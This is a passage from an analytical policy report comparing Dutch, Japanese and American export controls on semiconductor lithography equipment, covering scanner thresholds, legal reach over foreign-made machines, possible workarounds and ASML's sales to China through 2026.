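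The next additions took effect on 1 April 2025. Trade minister Reinette Klever said that the government saw growing security risks in uncontrolled exports of the equipment concerned (Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025)). The new list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), adds

- equipment designed to raise the output of a listed scanner by 1 percent or more;
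- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks;
- machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, and some that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm;
- more kinds of deposition equipment, and two kinds of cleaning equipment.

The first of these additions matters mostly for scanners that China already owns. A one percent increase in output is only about three wafers an hour on ASML's NXT:2100i, but across a hundred scanners it equals the output of one more machine.

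In November 2025 the European Commission added scanners with an overlay of up to 1.50 nm to the EU's common control list, and the Dutch government removed them from its own. Scanners with an overlay from 1.50 to 2.40 nm are still controlled under Dutch rather than EU rules, as the annex to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows.

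The change affects how long each control is likely to last. A Dutch minister can amend the national list alone, and the September 2024 extension took effect five days after it was signed. A later government could remove the NXT:1970i and 1980i from that list just as fast, but it would have to get the Commission to change the European list before it could lift the controls on the NXT:2000i and its successors.

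### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) began to control 23 more kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The law firm Baker McKenzie sorts them into eleven items for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The lithography items in the amending ordinance, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), cover

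- machines for making EUV pellicles;
- optical exposure machines for wafers, whether they step or scan, that use light of 193 nm or longer and have a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less;
- machines that apply, heat or develop photoresist made for EUV;
- EUV pellicles themselves.

Only the second item covers immersion scanners. The other three concern EUV, which China cannot buy, so they mainly affect its attempts to develop its own EUV production.

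Japan's 2023 scanner item had no overlay limit, so it covered practically every immersion scanner Nikon could offer, while the Dutch list covered only ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. METI revised this item and six others effective 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch extension. METI's slides, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), give other countries' latest controls and a level playing field as the reasons.

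By April 2026 the item covered only scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less, according to CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide from a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls. That limit almost certainly dates from the 2024 revision, because METI left the item unchanged when it amended the list in April 2025. If so, the Netherlands tightened its rule and Japan relaxed its own to the same figure on consecutive days, which suggests that pressure to match other countries' rules can loosen controls as well as tighten them.

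Japan's next amendment, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2025), followed the Dutch additions closely and includes the same 1 percent rule on output. It took effect on 28 May 2025, according to METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025). Unlike the Dutch list, Japan's has a separate item for equipment designed to bring an immersion scanner within both limits, 45 nm for resolution and 2.4 nm for overlay. The Dutch controls on parts and software for listed scanners probably cover some of the same upgrades.

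Several items on Japan's control list cover the same deposition processes as the American list of October 2022. American manufacturers had expected Tokyo Electron to take over their Chinese business in these machines, but it now needs a licence to export them.

The Dutch list of 2023 was much shorter, with six kinds of equipment, but in 2025 the government added several items that Japan already controlled. One is equipment for depositing films of silicon and carbon. Both countries control machines that deposit these films in gaps less than 70 nm wide and spaced less than 100 nm apart, if the film's dielectric constant (a measure of how it behaves in an electric field) is below 5.3.

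The three governments also use the same limits for inspection machines. CISTEC (2026) prints the American entry next to the Japanese one but warns that the two may not correspond exactly. Both start at defects of 21 nm on wafers of 300 mm or more and list the same four kinds of light or electron source. The Dutch entry has the same figures. The governments are unlikely to have chosen 21 nm and, for the electron beam, 1.65 nm independently, so they either drafted these entries together or copied them.

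### Why the resolution test spares dry scanners

The Dutch and Japanese rules define resolution by the same formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh criterion with k₁ fixed at its physical minimum, so it gives a finer resolution than a factory would attempt in practice. Officials can apply it using only two figures from the specification, without knowing how well the buyer runs its process.

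Japan's list also contains an older test with the same 45 nm threshold but a constant of 0.35. The table applies both tests to 193 nm light.

| Scanner | Numerical aperture | Result with 0.25 | Result with 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dry ArF | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 72.6 nm |
| Best conceivable dry ArF | 1.00 | 48.3 nm | 67.6 nm |
| Immersion | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm |

With the constant at 0.25, an ArF scanner needs an aperture of 0.25 × 193 / 45, or 1.07, to reach 45 nm. Dry scanners can't reach it because their aperture cannot exceed 1. The NXT:2000i has an aperture of 1.35, according to Flaherty's *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, so its resolution is well below 45 nm. KrF scanners fall even further short than dry ArF machines because their wavelength is longer. An immersion scanner with an aperture below 1.07 would also fall short, but modern ones are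 well above that.

Under the older constant, immersion scanners would be controlled only if their numerical aperture reached 1.50, which is impossible with water because its refractive index is 1.44. METI brought these scanners under control by changing the constant and keeping the 45 nm threshold. Keeping the older constant and raising the threshold to 63 nm would have had the same effect.

The exemption for dry scanners is deliberate. It lets factories that make older chips keep buying these machines, but it also leaves open the quadruple-patterning route to 7 nm that SemiAnalysis described.

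### What the overlay limits measure

ASML's and Nikon's best immersion scanners all have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the resolution test gives 35.7 nm for each. The rules therefore have to use overlay to distinguish better machines from worse ones.

The Dutch rule uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. The chuck is the platform that holds the wafer. This measure excludes the mismatch between different machines, so it is usually smaller than the overlay a factory gets when it moves wafers from one scanner to another. Japan's rule also refers to overlay on a single machine.

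Nikon's 2.1 nm figure for the NSR-S636E is for alignment between two machines. A single machine should align with itself at least that well, which puts the model within Japan's 2.4 nm limit. This is consistent with Nikon's notice that Japanese law controls the model's export.

The dates when ASML's models began to need a Dutch licence roughly indicate their overlay. The NXT:2000i and its successors needed a licence from the start, so their overlay must be 1.50 nm or less. The NXT:1970i and 1980i needed one only after the extension, so theirs must be between 1.50 and 2.40 nm.

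In October 2022 the American control list covered EUV scanners but not immersion scanners. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security added immersion scanners, with the same 45 nm test and the same two overlay bands. The table shows which of the three lists cover each of the main models. A dash means the machine does not ship from that country. The American column shows whether the specification is on the list, not whether American law applies to a particular shipment.

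| | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML EUV scanners | Licence required; none exported to China | – | Listed |
| ASML NXT:2000i and later | Licence since September 2023 | – | Listed |
| ASML NXT:1970i and 1980i | Licence since September 2024 | – | Listed |
| ASML NXT:1965i | Not listed (inferred below) | – | Not listed |
| Nikon NSR-S636E | – | Licence required | Listed |
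| Nikon immersion scanners with overlay above 2.4 nm | – | Licence from July 2023, apparently until September 2024 | Not listed |
| Dry scanners | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Buyers covered | All outside the EU | All outside Japan | China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo; separate rule for factories making advanced chips |
| How officials decide | Case by case | Case by case, with simpler procedures for trusted countries | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for certain foreign-owned ones |

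### Buyers, uses and licensing decisions

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan mentions China in its control list. The Dutch government described its measure as "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). ASML therefore needs a licence to send an NXT:2000i to Taiwan as well as to Shanghai. CSIS points out in its introduction to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Japan's rules also apply regardless of destination, although much of the press coverage assumed China was the target.

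Japan nevertheless treats destinations differently once an exporter applies for a licence. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) explains that bulk licences spare exporters from applying for every shipment. For the United States and other trusted countries, an exporter can get a general licence for a combination of goods and destinations. For China, it can get a bulk licence only for repeated sales to a single existing customer, and otherwise needs an individual licence each time. This puts a new Chinese chipmaker at a disadvantage to an established one, whatever it plans to make.

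The Dutch government decides licence applications case by case and has stressed that the measure is not an export ban (Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024)). Applicants must name the final user, and officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of intended use. The government can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it on grounds of foreign or security policy. None of the Dutch texts requires officials to refuse any class of buyer.

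American officials refuse licences by default, at least for Chinese-owned factories, but whether a sale needs a licence can depend on what the factory makes. Before the Dutch extension, the American requirement for ASML's NXT:1980i applied only to factories making advanced chips, so ASML needed no licence to sell one to a Chinese plant making only 28 nm chips. The Dutch rule requires a licence for that sale. It therefore covers more sales, but it does not specify which ones the government will refuse. The result is the same as under the American rule if Dutch officials approve the 28 nm plant and refuse a 7 nm plant, but weaker if they believe a buyer that misstates how it will use the machine.

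The American use test also covers unlisted goods, even ordinary parts. The Dutch order has no equivalent. Dutch and Japanese firms can service scanners in Chinese factories where American firms may not, although they need licences to export controlled parts and technology.

### What the allies can legally do

The Dutch order rests on an EU regulation that lets a member state require export licenses for goods outside the common list, but only for public security, which includes preventing terrorism, or for human rights. The government therefore cannot restrict ASML's exports merely to preserve a Western lead in chips or because the United States asks it to. This helps explain why the explanatory notes to the 2023 order and its September 2024 and January 2025 amendments all refer to military uses. The 2023 order stretches the public security justification a little by also citing unspecified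 long-term risks to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

The national order also applies only to exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU. If ASML delivered an NXT:1980i to a German factory that later resold it to China, the Dutch order would not cover the resale. The common European list, adopted in 2025, closed this gap for the NXT:2000i and later models but not for older ones.

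Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, METI licenses exports of listed goods and transfers of related technology. According to *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, individuals who violate the rules face up to ten years in prison, and companies face a fine of up to a billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. For a scanner worth 10 billion yen, the maximum fine would be 50 billion yen. METI can also bar a company from exporting for three years.

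Hogan Lovells identifies two powers that Japan lacks. The new rules do not restrict the re-export of a machine that was shipped abroad under licence. METI can ask the exporter to report a re-export, but the firm describes this as a goodwill agreement. The law also does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work for foreign chip companies. A Japanese lithography engineer living in Shanghai can advise a Chinese scanner maker, as long as no controlled technology leaves Japan in the process.

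The United States claims the authority to control certain goods after their first export and to forbid its citizens, wherever they live, to support advanced Chinese chipmaking. An ally could therefore copy the American list of controlled goods word for word and still have a weaker rule, because its law applies only within its borders.

### The scanner that falls outside the limits

On 21 April 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to talk to the Dutch government about an ASML scanner that, according to press reports, the company planned to begin shipping to China by the end of the year. The committee's summary, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), identifies the machine as the NXT:1965i.

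ASML can most likely ship the NXT:1965i without a licence because of the overlay limit. The machine is an immersion scanner, so it should easily meet the resolution test, and it would need an overlay above 2.40 nm to stay off the Dutch list. That is consistent with Moolenaar's description of the NXT:1980i as the more capable machine. The American list has the same limit, so the Dutch rules do not depart from American policy on this point. Moolenaar accused ASML of "exploiting a crucial loophole", but the company would be selling a product that all three governments chose to leave uncontrolled.

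He has a stronger case on the substance. A sharp limit makes little sense for a property that changes gradually. If a factory uses two exposures to print a pattern of 20 nm lines and gaps, an alignment error of 2.4 nm leaves gaps of 17.6 and 22.4 nm, and an error of 2.5 nm leaves 17.5 and 22.5 nm. No chipmaker would consider a machine on one side of the limit useful and one on the other side useless. A weaker scanner can also help indirectly, because only a dozen or so layers of a 7 nm chip are critical. A factory could use the new machines for less demanding layers and keep its better scanners for the critical ones.

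Moolenaar predicted that the shipments would "materially accelerate" China's production of AI chips. The effect depends on how many machines ASML ships, how far their overlay exceeds the limit and which factories get them. A plant that makes only 28 nm chips would contribute little to AI chip production.

His minimum request was that the Dutch treat the NXT:1965i no more permissively than the NXT:1980i at any Chinese factory. The Dutch trade minister could list the machine within days, as the 2024 extension showed. But if the Dutch extended the limit, their list would no longer match the American and Japanese lists unless those governments extended theirs too, and Japan appears to have loosened its own rule in 2024 to achieve that match. A Dutch extension alone would also leave Nikon free to sell a comparable machine.

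The Dutch and Japanese rules use almost exactly the same machine specifications as the American ones, and leave the same gap above 2.40 nm. They do not share the American presumption of denial, test of what a factory makes, or authority over people and goods abroad. The MATCH Act, a U.S. bill of 2026, is meant to reduce these differences. Whether a Chinese buyer can get a listed scanner depends less on the text of the Dutch or Japanese rules than on how officials in The Hague and Tokyo use the discretion those rules give them.

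## How far a government's reach follows a company's nationality

Dutch and Japanese officials can use that discretion only over goods and technology leaving their countries, whereas American law also covers some machines that foreign companies build in their own countries. Whether ASML or Nikon could avoid its home government's controls by moving production abroad therefore depends partly on American law and partly on how hard it is to move a scanner factory.

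### What a government can base its authority on

A government can claim authority over the sale of a machine because of

- the place it leaves from;
- parts in it that come from the government's own country;
- domestic technology that someone used to make it;
- the nationality of the people or companies involved;
- the identity of the buyer, or the location of the buyer's headquarters.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American export law applies to everything in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere in the world. The de minimis rule extends it to foreign-made machines with enough American content. For machines going to China, controlled American components must usually exceed 25 percent of the machine's value, or about $20.6 million for an immersion scanner at ASML's average 2025 price of $82.5 million.

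The foreign direct product rule covers some machines with no American parts if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also required "U.S. persons", meaning American companies as well as individuals, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

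The Dutch and Japanese governments base their export controls almost entirely on the place of export. In a CSIS report, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) found that no allied government has a meaningful equivalent of the U.S. foreign direct product rule.

| Basis for control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of export | Yes | Yes | Yes |
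| Domestic content in a foreign-made machine | Yes | No | No |
| Domestic technology used to make it | Yes | No | No |
| Nationality of people or companies | Yes, including for advanced chip production | Only for weapons-related uses | Only for weapons-related uses |
| Buyer's identity or headquarters | Yes | No list of restricted buyers | List covers only weapons-related buyers |

Dutch, Japanese and U.S. controls on people differ partly because the governments interpret similar rules differently. All three restrict services that support weapons of mass destruction. The United States decided that advanced chip production could support such weapons and applied its restriction to chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan have not done the same.

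The United States restricts buyers mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. Some rules instead depend on where the buyer's parent company is based. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that test for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

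A September 2025 rule from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions on companies on U.S. restricted-party lists to firms they own by half or more, but the Bureau suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically face its parent's restrictions.

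### The American claim to two Dutch machines

The United States began controlling exports of ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i in 2023, and the Netherlands did so in 2024. Before October 2023, ASML could apparently ship both models to China without a licence from either government. The Dutch list covered only scanners with a smaller overlay error, and the two models seem to have contained too little American content to reach the 25 percent threshold for U.S. control.

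That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the threshold for scanners of this type through section 734.4(a)(3) of its regulations. After that, any amount of controlled American content brought such a scanner under American law if the buyer would use it to develop or produce advanced logic chips. The only exception is when the country that first exported the machine has put that type of machine on its own control list.

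The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in a footnote to the original version of the rule that Japan had listed immersion scanners in July 2023. The footnote did not mention the Netherlands, which had not yet listed these models. Only ASML and Nikon made such scanners for export, and Japan's listing exempted Nikon, so the rule affected only ASML, although it named no company.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American claim meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with two separate licensing systems, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

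The governments resolved the matter within three days in September 2024. The Commerce Department updated its rules on the 5th. On the 6th, the Dutch government announced its own licence requirement, which used American wording in its passages on lithography and took effect on the 7th. Under section 734.4(a)(3), the Dutch requirement ended the American one, as ASML noted. The American footnote now lists the Netherlands alongside Japan, although it dates the Dutch listing to 9 September.

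The United States gave up control of individual licences but kept its claim to jurisdiction over the machines. The exception had been in the section since 2023, and the Dutch government met its condition by putting the two models on its own control list. If a later Dutch government removed them, the American requirement would return without any new decision in Washington. The control is therefore harder to undo than it would be under Dutch law alone.

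The exception's weakness is that it depends on whether the Netherlands lists the machine, not on whether it refuses licences. A Dutch government that approved every sale to a Chinese 7 nm factory would still meet the condition. Washington could change the regulation in response, but that would reopen the sovereignty dispute that the 2024 arrangement settled.

### The December 2024 rule and its exemption for allies

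The zero threshold covered one group of scanners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American authority to many more kinds of foreign-made chipmaking equipment from December 2024. The Bureau's reason was that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign machines that depended on American technology or on components made with it.

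The rule has two parts. The first covers the most sensitive equipment, including EUV scanners and the better immersion scanners, if it is going to anyone in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The second covers a wider range of equipment going to companies that the Bureau has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their role in advanced chipmaking. By August 2026, the second part also covered equipment for any factory in China or the other embargoed countries that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list.

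Both parts can apply because of a single chip inside the machine. Suppose a scanner contains a controller chip from a factory in Taiwan:

1. The factory used at least one machine that was itself a product of American technology.
2. The chip therefore counts as a product of that technology.
3. The scanner contains the chip, so American export law applies to the scanner.

The Bureau presumes that every chip meets the first step, because it found that American tools are so common in chip factories. An exporter who disagrees has to investigate before shipping. In 2019, American officials could not block the sale of an EUV machine because its American content was worth too little. Under the 2024 rule, a $10 chip would be enough for them to claim authority over an $82.5 million scanner.

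Yet under the country-wide part of the rule, companies do not need an American licence to export from the 33 countries listed in an annex, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (2024). The annex includes the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The part on named companies generally exempts the same countries. Neither exemption covers a company with a Chinese parent, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by exporting through a subsidiary in Rotterdam.

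The Bureau explained that the exempt governments belong to international export control agreements and have the authority to control the key equipment themselves, but it did not require all of them to have used that authority. South Korea would have to do more to be exempt. According to CSIS, the rule restricts South Korean equipment makers even when they ship from home, though the country could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

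The exemption is also easier to withdraw than a treaty commitment would be. The regulations still treat a Dutch or Japanese scanner bound for China as subject to American law, and only waive the licence requirement. The Bureau could remove a country from the annex by amending its own rules, which it can legally do without public consultation. Complying with its own country's law does not excuse a company from American law. How far the United States could enforce a licence requirement that the Dutch government opposed is a separate question, which the MATCH Act would make more pressing.

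Allied controls also affect how strictly the United States treats its own exporters. For sales to Footnote 5 companies, American officials normally review an application case by case if a foreign machine does the same job and needs no licence under the rule. An unrestricted foreign machine can therefore make the United States less likely to refuse a licence, as well as replace the American machine. This supports the claim that matching controls make the restrictions last longer.

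### Moving production or selling through subsidiaries

Japanese companies have avoided an export control before by moving production abroad. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This defeated much of the purpose of the controls, but it was legal because the goods no longer left Japan, even though the companies making them were still Japanese.

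A scanner factory would be much harder to move. ASML would still depend on Zeiss's lenses from Germany, and Nikon would have to move its own lens-making or keep sending lenses from Japan. Either company would need experienced staff at the new site and would have to show that machines built there could match the overlay of the old ones. A company planning the move would also have to assume that governments could change the rules several times before the new plant shipped a machine.

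The move itself could also require permission, because both governments license the technology needed to make listed scanners. An ASML factory in China would be a closer parallel to the chemicals case, and ASML would have to send it controlled technology and parts from the Netherlands. American law would matter more if ASML built the factory elsewhere. If it shipped from Singapore or Malaysia, for example, ASML would not have the exemption that covers its shipments from the Netherlands, and it would need an American licence to send its better immersion scanners to China.

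ASML has little reason to use this legal gap, since demand will probably exceed its capacity anyway. Nikon has more to gain from Chinese orders but less money for a new factory. So although the chemicals case shows that the gap exists, it is little guide to how likely scanner makers are to use it.

Selling through a subsidiary takes less time than building a factory. But ASML needs a Dutch licence to send a listed scanner to a subsidiary outside the EU, and has to name the final user. An ASML subsidiary in a country outside Washington's main groups of trusted partners would need an American licence to sell an NXT:1980i to a Footnote 5 company, even though ASML would not need one to ship the same machine from the Netherlands.

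The Dutch order does not cover resale of the 1980i from another EU country, which is a weaker point in the controls. The EU publishes its members' national lists so that governments can coordinate, but Allen and Goldston found that insufficient consultation and differing national laws complicate this. They also describe a disagreement between allies in March 2024, when American officials reportedly asked Germany to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China and the German government was reluctant. Having suppliers in several countries makes a scanner factory hard to move, but it also means that German officials decide whether a part can be exported from Germany, whatever the Dutch decide about the finished machine.

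Removing American parts would not help ASML avoid the 2024 rule or the Dutch list. Even if ASML replaced the lasers from its American subsidiary Cymer, the scanner would still contain chips made with American tools. A machine shipped from the Netherlands would also still need a Dutch licence, whatever the origin of its parts. Removing American parts was a plausible response to the 25 percent threshold, and perhaps to the zero threshold for the 1970i and 1980i.

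### American toolmakers with factories abroad

American companies could once hope to supply China more freely from foreign plants. According to CSIS, an early gap in the controls let Chinese firms obtain American companies' equipment, components and spare parts through foreign partners without a licence. A machine built abroad with less than 25 percent controlled American content could be exempt under the de minimis rule, although the American parent still needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China.

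The 2024 rule closes most of this gap. A machine from an American-owned plant in Singapore or Malaysia will almost certainly contain a chip that brings it under the rule, and neither country is exempt. For sales to Footnote 5 companies, the rule is stricter on American owners than on Dutch or Japanese ones, because the United States is not in the annex of exempt countries. An American-owned subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence for several more categories of equipment than a Dutch-owned one, which needs a licence only for the category that includes the NXT:1980i.

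A plant in Japan or Germany would have more freedom. On a literal reading, the exemption covers any exporter located there, including an American subsidiary, unless it has a parent in China or another embargoed country. The plant would still have to follow local export law, and its American parent would remain subject to the rules on U.S. persons. But for equipment that Japan or Germany does not list, the owner's nationality would be one of the few remaining obstacles. The place of export matters most for Dutch and Japanese companies, but American companies are also restricted by their nationality.

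### Used machines and upgrades

Resale is a more practical workaround than relocation because the machine already exists. American law treats a shipment that passes through another country as a shipment to its final destination, and it can also require a licence for a change of user or use within China. A chipmaker in South Korea or Taiwan would need an American licence to sell one of the better immersion scanners to China, since neither country is exempt. In an exempt country, local law would determine whether the sale was allowed, because the Dutch and Japanese controls do not follow the machine abroad.

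These rules require someone to know where the machine is going. In 2024 the Bureau published a list of warning signs for exporters, including an order from a distributor that has no factory, a machine with an unclear licence history, and a request to maintain a machine altered for more advanced work. The list indicates which kinds of evasion officials expected, but not how often they occur.

The first of these signs is useful because the maker's engineers normally install a scanner and adjust it to the customer's process, so a middleman cannot easily hide the real user of a new machine. The maker has less control over a used one. The buyer might hire engineers with the right experience, and a buyer who wants an older machine for less critical layers can accept a lower standard. Without the maker's help, the buyer would still risk poor overlay and long stoppages, which matter most in a 7 nm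 factory.

Upgrades are harder to control than whole machines. An upgrade of the kind the American Enterprise Institute describes may be a component, a set of software corrections or a better way of running the machine, none of which requires moving a scanner across a border. The three governments require licenses for many such parts and programs, but they have little control over what Chinese engineers develop themselves.

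The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to extend its control over software after delivery. Since December 2024, a key that renews access to software or hardware has needed the same permission as the product itself. If the United States restricts a product after the sale, later renewals need a licence too. The rule applies only to products that are under U.S. jurisdiction and need a new key to keep running.

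A company's nationality therefore limits workarounds most for new scanners, mainly because the factories, suppliers and installation staff are hard to replace. It limits the resale of used scanners less, and upgrades least. A Dutch or Japanese control is strongest before the buyer's first machine arrives, when the buyer needs the whole company's support.

### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

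In June 2026, according to Bloomberg, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives in meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine, the most tightly controlled type of scanner, could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) and *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (NL Times, 2026) both rely on the Bloomberg report, so they do not independently confirm the accusation.

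ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. It also argued that nobody could move or run such a machine without its knowledge. An EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML has built only a small number.

U.S. officials offered no public evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had proof that a machine was in China. Senior officials said anonymously that they had signs that ASML had acted in bad faith, and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment. They declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive. American officials had raised similar suspicions before, also without publishing proof.

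*How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the suggestion. EUV scanners arrive in large cargo planes, and customers need extensive help to install and calibrate them. A working EUV machine in China is therefore very unlikely, even if someone other than ASML had sent it. ASML has a commercial interest in denying the accusation, but its argument about delivery and installation does not depend on trusting the company.

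The argument is weaker for components. A mirror or a sensor can be shipped without a dedicated cargo plane, and ASML's denial covers only items specially designed for EUV machines, not general-purpose parts that could also go into one. Know-how is even easier to move. In 2018, an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. If the American officials have evidence, it more plausibly concerns parts or technology than a complete machine.

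## What China bought after the controls, and what it could make

Chinese factories bought many more DUV scanners after October 2022 than before. ASML's machine sales to China were about four times as large in 2024 as in 2022, although the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had all tightened their rules in between. The three governments wanted to keep machines out of advanced factories rather than out of China altogether, so higher sales alone do not show that the allied controls failed. Any effect must be found in which machines China bought and what it made with them.

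### ASML's sales to China since 2021

The table covers ASML's system sales, meaning its scanners and its measuring and inspection machines but not servicing or upgrades. The shares for 2021 to 2023 come from ASML's results for those years, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The last row is a forecast that includes servicing. It combines ASML's guidance for total sales, from 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), with the Chinese share that Zhang (2026) reported in October in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

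| Year | ASML sales worldwide | China's share | Sales to China | New rules that affected immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €13.7 billion | 16% | €2.2 billion | None |
| 2022 | €15.4 billion | 14% | €2.2 billion | October: U.S. controls, which do not stop Dutch scanners |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion | July: Japan. September: Dutch licences for the NXT:2000i and later. Autumn: U.S. claim to the 1970i and 1980i for advanced factories |
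| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion | September: Dutch licences for the 1970i and 1980i. December: wider U.S. rule, with allies exempt |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion | April: Dutch licences for some upgrades |
| 2026 (forecast, with servicing) | €44–45 billion | about 20% | about €8.9 billion | None |

China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Caixin Global (2026) says a backlog fuelled the surge, meaning that ASML was delivering machines Chinese customers had ordered earlier, some presumably before the American rules of October 2022.

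ASML has since predicted a decline several times, and each time China bought more than the company expected. China accounted for 27 percent of system sales in each of the first two quarters of 2025, and ASML forecast a little over 25 percent for the year (TrendForce, 2025). The share rose to 42 percent in the third quarter (ICT Business, *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*) and ended the year at 33 percent. ASML's *Financial performance* says the company's DUV business in China was stronger than anticipated.

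In October 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025)). China's share of sales did fall, but their value hardly changed. At the start of 2026, China's expected 20 percent share of ASML's revenue was worth about €7.3 billion. The company then raised its forecast for total sales three times and left China's share unchanged, which added about €1.6 billion to expected sales to China. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said in July that the extra demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for China's own market, according to 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化*.

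Servicing and upgrades made up a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025. If the same proportion holds for China in 2026, China will buy about €6.7 billion of machines, down from €8.1 billion. The actual fall is probably smaller, because much of ASML's servicing revenue comes from EUV machines, which China does not have. China's share has halved since 2024 mostly because the rest of the world is buying much more.

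### How many were immersion scanners

Revenue includes older scanners that no government restricts, so it is a poor guide to China's purchases of the immersion scanners that matter for 7 nm chips. But ASML (2025) breaks down worldwide system sales by type, so a minimum can be calculated. China's purchases cannot have included EUV scanners, and everything ASML sold in 2024 apart from EUV and immersion scanners came to €3.8 billion worldwide. Even if China had bought all of it, the other €5.1 billion of the €8.9 billion China spent would have gone to immersion scanners. That is enough for 69 machines at that year's average price of €75 million.

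China did not buy every dry scanner and inspection machine in the world, so the true number is higher. The last column assumes it bought half of them.

| Year | ASML immersion scanners sold worldwide | Minimum for China | If China bought half of the other non-EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 | 36 | 62 |
| 2024 | 129 | 69 | 94 |
| 2025 | 131 | 70 | 86 |

The estimate that Chinese customers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion systems in 2024 implies about 90 machines, close to the 94 in the last column. All these figures assume that China paid the average price. It probably paid less because it had more trouble buying the newest models, and if so, it bought more machines than these figures show.

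Nikon added very little to China's supply of immersion scanners. It sold 18 worldwide in the four years to March 2026. Even if all of them had gone to China, ASML would have supplied roughly ten times as many there in 2023 to 2025 alone.

Dutch officials must have approved most of the 70 or more immersion scanners that China received in 2025. Throughout that year, every ASML immersion scanner with an overlay of 2.40 nm or less needed a licence to go to China. The unlisted NXT:1965i was not due to ship until 2026, and ASML's sales of used machines of every type came to only €576 million worldwide. Some of the scanners may have gone to foreign-owned factories in China, and the rest may all have gone to plants that make older chips. But the Dutch extension of September 2024 did not visibly limit the number of immersion scanners entering China.

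### What the trade data show

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, searched customs records for signs of backfilling, in which foreign sales replace American ones (*Throwing sand in the chips*, 2026).

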